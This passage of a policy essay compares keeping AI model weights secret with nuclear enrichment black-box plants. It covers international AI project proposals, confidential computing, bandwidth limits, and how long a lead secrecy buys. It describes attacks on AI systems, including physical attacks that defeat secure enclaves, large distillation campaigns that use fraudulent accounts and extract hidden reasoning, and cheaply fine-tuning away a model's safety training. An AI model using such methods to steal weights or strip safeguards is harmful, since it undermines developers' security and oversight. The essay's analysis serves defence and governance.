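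A rough calculation shows how much a quota could allow. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size planned for each of Europe's "Gigafactories", and give a partner 10% of its time. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The partner's share is then

0.1 × 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The partner could do a run of that size in about two months, and six of them in a year.

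This would not put the partner at today's frontier, but algorithms have improved since GPT-4, so the same amount of computing now produces a better model. The partner could also start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and use its quota to improve it. The partner's engineers would gain practice in training large models, the kind of skill that states with stolen centrifuge drawings struggled to acquire.

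Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the AI input that governments can most easily deny to others, because data, algorithms and trained models are so easy to copy. A technology holder that grants a compute quota therefore keeps its weights safe by giving away the input it could most reliably have withheld. It could try to limit the quota with a mechanism that Sastry and colleagues discuss, a physical limit on the connections between chips that would make large training runs impractical. This is probably the nearest equivalent to a cascade with too few stages to reach weapons grade.

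### Belfield's central plant

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars who propose international AI bodies have drawn on many precedents, including civil aviation and the physics laboratory CERN. Belfield draws on enrichment directly. He proposes that the US government, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to train the most capable AI models. He takes its structure from the F-35 fighter programme, where a country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft.

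The partners would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train a model on it. American security agencies would guard the site. The US government would probably make the decisions and consult its allies without giving them a vote, but the allies could withdraw.

Belfield offers two ways to share the finished model. Users in member countries could query it at the centre, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies, which would adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. An international AI agency would check that the licensed bodies did not copy the weights or give the model dangerous abilities, just as the IAEA watches for diverted uranium.

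The comparison makes sending weights look safer than it is. A power station that diverts fuel has less left, and someone must still enrich the diverted fuel further before it can be used in a weapon. A licensed body that copies the weights keeps the originals, and altering a model can be very cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undermined a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. They used the developer's service for customising the model, so the technology holder would have to restrict customisation even under hosted queries.

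Belfield's partnership would also pass its chips on to licensed bodies in member countries once it had finished training with them. Those bodies would then have their own computing capacity, one generation behind the partnership's. To stay ahead, the partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them.

Belfield acknowledges that allies increase the risk of espionage, and mentions Klaus Fuchs, the Manhattan Project spy who had British citizenship. The project also gives allies a reason for caution, because the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb after the war, even though both had contributed research and scientists. An ally that sends its best researchers to an American cluster could similarly be denied access to what they help develop.

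### A monopoly with shared benefits

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. Member states would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere. Cloud companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, would enforce the ban. The partner with a 10% quota in the example above would pass this limit in three days.

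The consortium's researchers would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, sign secrecy agreements, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Secrecy rules did not stop Khan, but under MAGIC a departing researcher would at least have nowhere to use the knowledge legally. Members would first receive scientific results, such as medical discoveries, and later a share of the economic gains from more general systems. Even research findings would need vetting before they went to member states.

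In some versions, the consortium would also run a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while it monitored their use. This would be a compute quota combined with a ban on large training runs, and the ban would remove most of the problem with quotas if it worked. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether the ban is politically feasible. They also accept that admitting more countries makes secrecy harder, and suggest that many could join the ban while few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up their own development in return for benefits that others decide to release, which is a stricter version of the bargain Iran turned down at Angarsk.

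### Partners without a technology holder

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that would exclude both the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to compete alone. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* makes a similar case for middle powers. Such a group would face a different problem, because no member has a leading model to hide from the others. Abecassis and colleagues want an agreement that protects what each member already owns and shares what they develop together, including industrial secrets, since AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents.

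A shared AI cluster would be closer to the Almelo partnership of 1970 than to a black box. The founding members would decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or publish them. If they published the weights, they could no longer withhold the models from outsiders. Secrecy inside the group would matter mainly if one member got well ahead of the others or an American company joined.

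### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete proposal of 2026 is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a working note with a draft treaty and a warning that its specifics are almost certainly off. The proposal takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global system of communications satellites.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members could buy advanced chips but would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a generous limit of about fifty times the compute used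 to train GPT-4. Other countries that respected the limit could query the hosted models and would get a share of the profits.

The proposal also aims to withhold the model from its most powerful member. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six of the nine founders. Leaders of all the founding states would also have switches that could shut down the data centres.

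These switches would let each founder turn off every other founder's machines, whereas a disabling device in a black-box enrichment plant works in only one direction. This may be easier to accept, but it would also let one angry government interrupt the service for all.

Splitting the weights would protect a stored copy better than a running model, because running the model requires the complete weights. It would not protect the training methods. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop its models, so the practical skill would stay with the staff of a few mostly American firms. If the United States took over the data centres on its soil, it might still be the country best able to train the next model, even if it lost the current one.

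In an online discussion of Forethought's companion report, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a reader objected that a multinational project could hardly stop its technology from spreading. A respondent answered that membership could be small and security strict, and that members would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves, but conceded that Intelsat had shared all its technical information, whereas an AGI project might share only encrypted pieces of the weights. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for dividing votes and profits among governments, but not for keeping secrets from them, for which ETC is the better precedent.

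## How model weights can be kept secret on shared hardware

Encryption protects a stored model well, because a thief who copies the file cannot use it without the key. But the weights normally have to be decrypted to run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, reports that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. On an ordinary server, the weights are therefore unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and whoever administers the server can copy them.

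Confidential computing keeps model weights secret by running the model inside protected hardware that the machine's owner cannot read. It matters most when a partner hosts sealed weights in its own data centre. It could also help a partner that uses a compute quota to train its own model on someone else's machines.

### From encrypted file to answer

The technology holder first encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the host. The host can keep the file on ordinary storage, since it is useless without the key.

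The host then starts a loading program in an isolated part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment. As the machine starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the software it loads. If anyone alters the software, its fingerprint changes. The chip signs a report of these fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that neither the host nor any software can read this key. Producing and checking the signed report is called attestation.

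The loading program sends the report and a temporary public key to a key server. The server compares the fingerprints with those the technology holder has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only the loading program can open it. The encrypted key travels over the host's network, but the host cannot read it.

The program can now decrypt the weights inside protected memory and run the model. The hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chips, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation also encrypts traffic between the AI chips in one machine. The protected mode switches off debugging tools and performance counters, because they could reveal what the chip is doing. Users send encrypted questions and receive encrypted answers, and no other data should leave.

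Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to read its source code. Each party can also compile the code and check that the result matches the running program. The program should work with many models and contain none of the technology holder's secrets. A suspicious partner could then inspect everything except the weights, much as inspectors at an enrichment plant examine the pipes but not the rotors.

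The technology holder can use the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model. This is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the holder's administrator account there could change the rules and obtain the key. The holder can instead run its own key server, which is harder to build securely, or keep the key inside the protected environment. It can also keep the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the model.

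### Who has to trust whom

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party controls and what it should not see. The table adapts this to a partner's data centre and adds the chip maker.

| Party | What it must trust | What it should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Technology holder | The chip maker's hardware, the people who control key release, and the host's guards | Users' questions and the host's records |
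| Host | The loading program, which it can audit beforehand but not watch while it runs | Weights, keys and users' questions |
| User | The chip maker, the loading program, and the host to keep the service running | Weights |
| Chip maker | Its own factories to keep the signing keys secret | Weights and users' questions |

The host can still turn the machines off or block the network. Nvidia notes that confidential computing does not protect users against a malicious program supplied by the model's owner. A government that hosts a foreign model should therefore insist on the code audit, because the program might otherwise send officials' questions abroad.

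Everyone involved has to trust the chip maker. If its signing keys leaked, a host could forge the report and receive the key to the weights. Nvidia also runs a service that checks the reports from its own chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by outside researchers, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Black-box enrichment does not have this problem because ETC makes the centrifuges whose secrets it wants to protect, whereas an AI developer usually has to rely on another company's hardware to protect its weights.

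### Products and measured slowdowns

Companies already sell this protection. Nvidia publishes a design, last updated in June 2026 and aimed at developers of frontier models, for running proprietary models on a customer's own machines. The AI company Cohere offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to hide users' questions and answers from everyone who runs it, including Cohere.

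Several groups have measured how much confidential computing slows GPUs. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz tested Nvidia's H100 chip in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), as did *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and Nvidia tested its own B300.

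| Test | Chip | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4 to 8% less output |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | One H100 | About 21 to 30% longer waits |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0 to 7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | About 1 to 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30 to 40% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13% less output |

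The figures differ partly because some are for waiting time and others for total output, but software also has a large effect. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection hardly slows the arithmetic but adds at least 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to the AI chip. Software that bundles many instructions avoids most of this delay. The protection slows training more because the chips constantly exchange results, which the hardware has to encrypt.

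Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Nvidia sells the chips, so both companies probably benefit from low figures. But Chrapek and colleagues, two of them at ETH Zurich, also found a modest loss of output on older hardware. If the loss were 3%, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose the output of 3,000, which is probably acceptable for protecting a leading model.

Size is a more serious limit. A protected machine with eight B200s has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a 1,000-gigabyte model and some room for users' conversations. Asad and Grunseid did not measure larger systems, but they expect protected traffic between machines to be harder to handle. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack with the company's newer Rubin chips. A partner that wanted to hide its own training run from the cluster's owner would need the protection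 to work across thousands of chips.

### What Anthropic has said about frontier models

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the 2025 design guide, describes the company's work on protecting Claude's weights and users' data as early research. Not all the AI chips Anthropic used fully supported confidential computing, so it was developing a small trusted loader that sits between the chips and the rest of the system. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed, and it sends the decrypted weights only to the AI chip.

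This design depends on a cooperative host. The methods for sharing encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established, so Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security in the meantime. Relying on the provider is reasonable when it is a company with a contract and a reputation to protect, but it would not be enough in a state that the technology holder distrusts.

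Even with commercial hosts, people can disagree about how much protection was promised. On the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, and that this should include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy excluded this threat and doubted that these companies would try to steal the weights. Habryka also doubted it, giving about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A cloud company that tried would risk prosecution and the loss of its customers, but a government hosting the machines on its own territory controls the police and has fewer customers to lose.

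### Why a host with the machines is the hard case

Most computer security is designed to stop remote attackers, but a host has the machines in its own building for years. It can choose who enters, work on the machines without interruption, and buy identical chips to practise on.

In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat current protections. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel among those at risk. Intel's *TEE.fail* (October 2025) confirmed that its protections are still not meant to stop such attacks. AMD (2025) said it planned no fix for the same reason.

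Nvidia defines the threats its chips should resist slightly differently. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes basic physical attacks but excludes sophisticated ones. The company's later guidance for machines on a customer's site simply lists physical attack among the threats Nvidia does not protect against.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects to this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, because physical access is exactly the threat such hardware is supposed to handle. The makers' defence is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards the building. But Schneier is right about sealed weights in a partner's data centre, where the guards work for the party that the seal is meant to keep out.

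After a model is stolen, the chip maker can improve its next generation of chips and the technology holder can refuse to release more keys, but neither step can recover weights that the host has already copied.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a model gives its owner another defence. A thief who wants to send the weights out over the network has to move a very large file, while a text answer is small. If the technology holder caps the total flow of outgoing data, theft takes longer. For a model of 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes:

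10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3 years

If outbound data is limited to 1 megabyte a second, stealing the weights would take twelve days, which may give security staff time to notice. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take about three years, and the stolen model would probably be obsolete by then.

How much a bandwidth limit affects normal users depends on how many there are. Suppose each user receives text at 200 bytes a second, or roughly 50 short words or word fragments. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second could then serve only 50 users at once, while 1 megabyte a second could serve 5,000. A 1-megabyte image would take 100 seconds at the lower limit, even if nobody else used the service. Engineers would also need exceptions for logs, backups and moving models between sites, which a thief could try to exploit.

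A popular service cannot operate under such low limits. A million simultaneous users would need 200 megabytes a second, enough to copy the whole model out in less than an hour and a half. Even a thief who used only 1% of that bandwidth would finish in under six days. The limit also has to cover the whole cluster, because 100 machines each limited to 10 kilobytes a second could together send 1 megabyte a second.

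Limits on outgoing data work best for small services, or together with monitoring that detects unusual traffic. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Anthropic, they were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It hoped eventually to make the limits so low that a thief would be unlikely to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

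A host can bypass a limit in the network equipment because it owns the equipment. Anthropic has suggested that the trusted loader could enforce a limit itself, which would be harder to evade. But a host that managed to read the weights directly from the hardware could carry them out of the building on a disk.

Limits on outgoing data protect training methods even less. A 300-kilobyte document describing a new technique would take 30 seconds to send at a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can convey some methods.

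### The security levels of 2024 and where laboratories stand

The usual scale for judging such defences comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic hackers, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's company.

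At the time, according to SecurityWeek, RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures could take five years. Some of the work has begun, and in May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard for level 5 data centres.

Laboratories appear to be well below level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which fits Anthropic's description of its 2025 measures as aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise finds that current best practice falls short of level 5. The 2026 commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's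 restricted Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. The group reportedly gained use of the model, which is less serious than stealing its weights, but the case shows that a partner's staff can be a weak point.

A host government that wants the weights badly enough is an attacker at level 5, the top of RAND's security scale, and it already has the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's top two levels require protected hardware that resists physical attacks, keys that stay inside that hardware, and audited code. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of the kind shown in 2025, so their hardware cannot meet the first requirement by itself. The technology holder would have to add guards, locked rooms and its own staff.

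### Sealed casings and supplier crews

Enrichment suppliers have long restricted physical access to their technology, as ETC did when it assembled and closed its centrifuges itself at Areva's site. The owner of model weights could similarly install the servers itself, seal the racks and keep its own staff in the room. Physical attacks require someone at the machine, so having staff watch it constantly would probably help more than adding another layer of encryption. The staff would also have to check repairs and replacement parts.

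The host government could expel the crew, as it could at an enrichment plant. Centrifuges could still enrich uranium after their crew left, but an AI crew could protect more of its secrets by shutting down the machines before leaving. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys that protect a running model are temporary, and the hardware destroys them when it resets. The host would be left with chips and an encrypted file. It could use the chips for its own models, but it could not run the technology holder's model unless it had already copied the weights.

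Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, because no chip can be made completely tamper-proof. This is a sensible standard for checking whether a partner has used its chips for a forbidden training run, but it gives weaker protection to secret weights. Inspectors who find a broken seal at an enrichment plant may still have time to act before the host has enough material for a weapon, but by the time they find one on a server, the host may already have the whole model.

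## How outputs and staff reveal a model's abilities and methods

A buyer of enriched uranium learns almost nothing from it about building a centrifuge, but a buyer of a model's answers can use them to train its own model. So even if a technology holder keeps its weights on its own machines, where no host can attack the hardware, its customers can copy some of the model's abilities. Staff can also reveal the holder's training methods when they change jobs or work alongside a partner.

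### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The word once had a narrower meaning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The new model learned to match the probabilities that the old one gave to each possible output. In 2024 researchers used such probabilities to work out part of a commercial model through its public interface. Many providers have since restricted access to them, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

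Copying a model's abilities now relies mostly on the text it produces. The most useful text is the reasoning it writes out before an answer, because this shows how to break down a problem as well as what the result is. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, so the dispute is only about distilling someone else's model without permission.

Distillation does not need much text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount needed to distil R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at around 4 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At about 4 bytes each:

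4 × 10⁹ tokens × 4 bytes = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bytes

1.6 × 10¹⁰ bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 1.6 × 10⁴ seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

If outgoing data were limited to 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need twelve days to copy the weights of a 1-terabyte model but only an afternoon to copy enough text for distillation. At 10 kilobytes a second, the text would take under three weeks and the weights three years. The partner also doesn't need to break in, because it is already paying to receive the model's answers.

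### The complaints by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began privately raising concerns soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo's allegation that DeepSeek employees had masked the source of their requests and written code to collect the outputs. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood noted that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations.

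In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By September, Anthropic had named seven developers and reported much larger totals in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
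|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

Some of these exchanges came from people who did not know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers and saved exchanges for training. One customer's requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

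The American government took the companies' side. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Martindale reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

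Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, so its totals are probably sound. The agencies are less convincing about what the copying achieved. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and an earlier model, V3, includes GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1, so it can have helped only later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

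### How much ability the answers transfer

Epoch AI collected scores for R1 and for four smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH contain competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
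| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept 87 to 97% of R1's score on each test. The smallest did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An outsider copying a closed model would probably do worse, because DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning to train on. The smaller models also had some of their ability before distillation, but the table leaves out their earlier scores.

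Based on this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing. That is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains why the effect of distillation may be shrinking. Developers use another model's answers mainly early in training, to give their own model a basic ability at a new kind of task. This typically takes about a million good prompts, and writing them is often the hardest part. Developers still have to filter more data afterwards and run extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. As they put more effort into reinforcement learning, copied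 answers contribute less to the result. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese developers would not lose much if distillation stopped. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, which would be worst for the independent companies.

Copying may also improve test scores more than practical ability. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), imitation passes on the stronger model's answers but not its way of recovering from mistakes, which long tasks require.

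Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. It also reports that distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, a technology holder cannot keep such abilities from a partner just by refusing questions about weapons.

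The sceptics are probably right that distillation is not the core of Chinese AI development, since a company without chips and engineers could do little with another model's answers. But a company that has both would benefit a lot from a several-fold saving. A partner with only query access and a small computing budget could probably make a useful small model, but not one that rivals the technology holder's best.

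### Defences and their cost to honest partners

Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, so its first defence is to find out who its customers are. It can require users it suspects to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. The companies get around this through resellers that run thousands of false accounts. Some also buy saved conversations from third parties without contacting Anthropic. Martindale considers these purchases especially hard to stop.

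A partner in a shared cluster would pass any identity check, because the technology holder has already agreed to serve it. Being a known customer also makes the partner easier to hold responsible than someone using a false account. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economic model, finds that a large enough penalty always deters distillation if the company can detect it reliably. For a partner, the penalty could be losing a service it has paid billions to help build. But a technology holder might hesitate to cut off an ally on uncertain evidence.

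Rate limits, which cap how much each user can ask, work better on individual accounts than on governments. If a partner gives 100,000 officials access and each receives 2,000 tokens of answers a day, together they receive 200 million tokens a day, or 4 billion in 20 days. Most of this text would be poor training material, but a limit low enough to prevent distillation would also prevent ordinary office work.

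The technology holder therefore has to look at what users ask. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that a single distillation request looks like a legitimate one. Anthropic instead looks for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one ability. Monitoring prompts conflicts with confidential computing, which hides them from the technology holder. A detection program could run inside the protected hardware and report only suspicious patterns, but the partner would want to audit the program's code and would then know how to avoid detection.

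Hiding the model's reasoning has little downside for the provider and removes the most useful training material. OpenAI and Anthropic show users only a summary of the reasoning. The Chinese developers found ways to extract the full text, and Anthropic has since added further protections. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less reasoning.

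Even a 99% cut would have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million of its 151 million exchanges, more than the million prompts that Lambert mentions. Their usefulness would depend on how much reasoning they contained. Withholding reasoning also harms honest partners, because officials who use a model for medical or military decisions cannot fully check how it reached its advice.

Some researchers propose altering a model's text so that another model trained to copy it learns less. Libon and colleagues examined one such method. It lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40%, but it also lowered the original model's by 20%. The copier could recover part of the loss by deleting repetitive passages before training. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that the same method made the reasoning 27 to 47% less natural, as judged by another AI model, while the paper's own alternative made it at most about 6% less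 natural.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering a model's answers only for users suspected of distilling the model. This spares most users, but an honest partner under suspicion would get worse answers and might have no practical way to notice. A buyer of enriched uranium, by contrast, can weigh and test each delivery. A technology holder that wants allies to rely on its model should probably promise never to alter their answers this way, and cut them off openly if it has to.

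One company's defences also push copiers towards other companies. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to copy its cyber abilities and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Withholding an ability therefore works only if every developer that has it guards it. Exporters of enrichment technology agreed on common rules for the same reason.

### How training methods spread

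A model's answers reveal much more about what it can do than about how its developer trained it. They do not include the failed experiments, the rules for filtering data or the repairs to a training run that went wrong, so a distiller has to work out most of this.

Epoch AI describes several ways such knowledge still spreads. Researchers gossip and move between companies. Others reconstruct a method from whatever its inventor has published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers had built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing. Knowing that a method works also encourages others to put effort into it.

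A partner can also use a hosted model as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study model designs. This risk differs from distillation because Alibaba's engineers were getting help with their own methods, not just copying Claude's abilities.

A partner learns the most from joint training, because its engineers see which data the project uses, which experiments fail and how colleagues rescue a bad run. This could save the partner a lot of money on experiments, which use much more computing than final training runs at MiniMax and Zhipu. The engineers would also learn how to carry out the long later stages of training that Lambert describes, which a distiller has to develop without help. Iraq's centrifuge programme benefited similarly when German engineers came to work on it.

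A joint project could divide the work so that each engineer knows only one part, but this would slow the research, and colleagues will talk to each other anyway. A technology holder that wants to keep its methods secret is safer offering a partner the model's answers or computing time than a place on the training team. Even a partner that learned everything would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI assumes might take three months, while the technology holder kept improving its own.

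### How many months secrecy buys

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts, because a partner can download one without copying or stealing anything. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

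The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks.

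Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The figures also leave out any stronger models that companies keep to themselves. Secrecy explains only part of the lag, since the developers of open models also have fewer chips.

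Areva expected to need 10 to 15 years for its own centrifuge, which is 17 to 60 times as long as a lead of three to seven months. A government can build a plant, negotiate a treaty and change its policy within ten years, while three months is about the time the US Congress gets to review a single nuclear cooperation agreement.

A lead of a few months may still matter greatly. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when dangerous abilities will become available without safeguards, and defenders can use that time to fix their software. On Epoch AI's index, the lag is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and customers will pay for an improvement of that size. A company that uses its best models to speed up its own research could also turn a short lead into a longer one, and Epoch AI expects this possibility to become more important within a few years.

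This is a good reason to protect the newest model, but it doesn't mean a partner will lack a given ability for long. Enrichment suppliers can plausibly hope to keep a newcomer from making commercial centrifuges for a decade, while an AI developer can hope to keep its current model's abilities scarce only until the middle of next year, and must keep producing better models to stay ahead. Secrecy also gives the developer limited bargaining power, since a partner that dislikes the terms can download a model a few months older and run it without permission.

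## Who keeps control when partners cannot see inside

By withholding a model's weights, a technology holder can stop partners from using the model in ways it forbids, but this does not restrict the holder's own use. The holder can also cut off partners' access. Its lead over open-weight models may last only a few months, but that is long enough to use a new model's hacking abilities against a partner without equal defences, or to threaten to suspend access during a trade dispute.

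Enrichment partners faced less of this danger. The states that received black-box plants already had nuclear weapons, so the supplier's secrets gave it little military advantage over them. In a joint AI project, the partners' money and electricity may help train a model that only the technology holder is free to use. Once training ends, the holder can copy the weights to its own machines and run the model without the shared cluster. The partners should settle the terms before training starts, when they have the most bargaining power.

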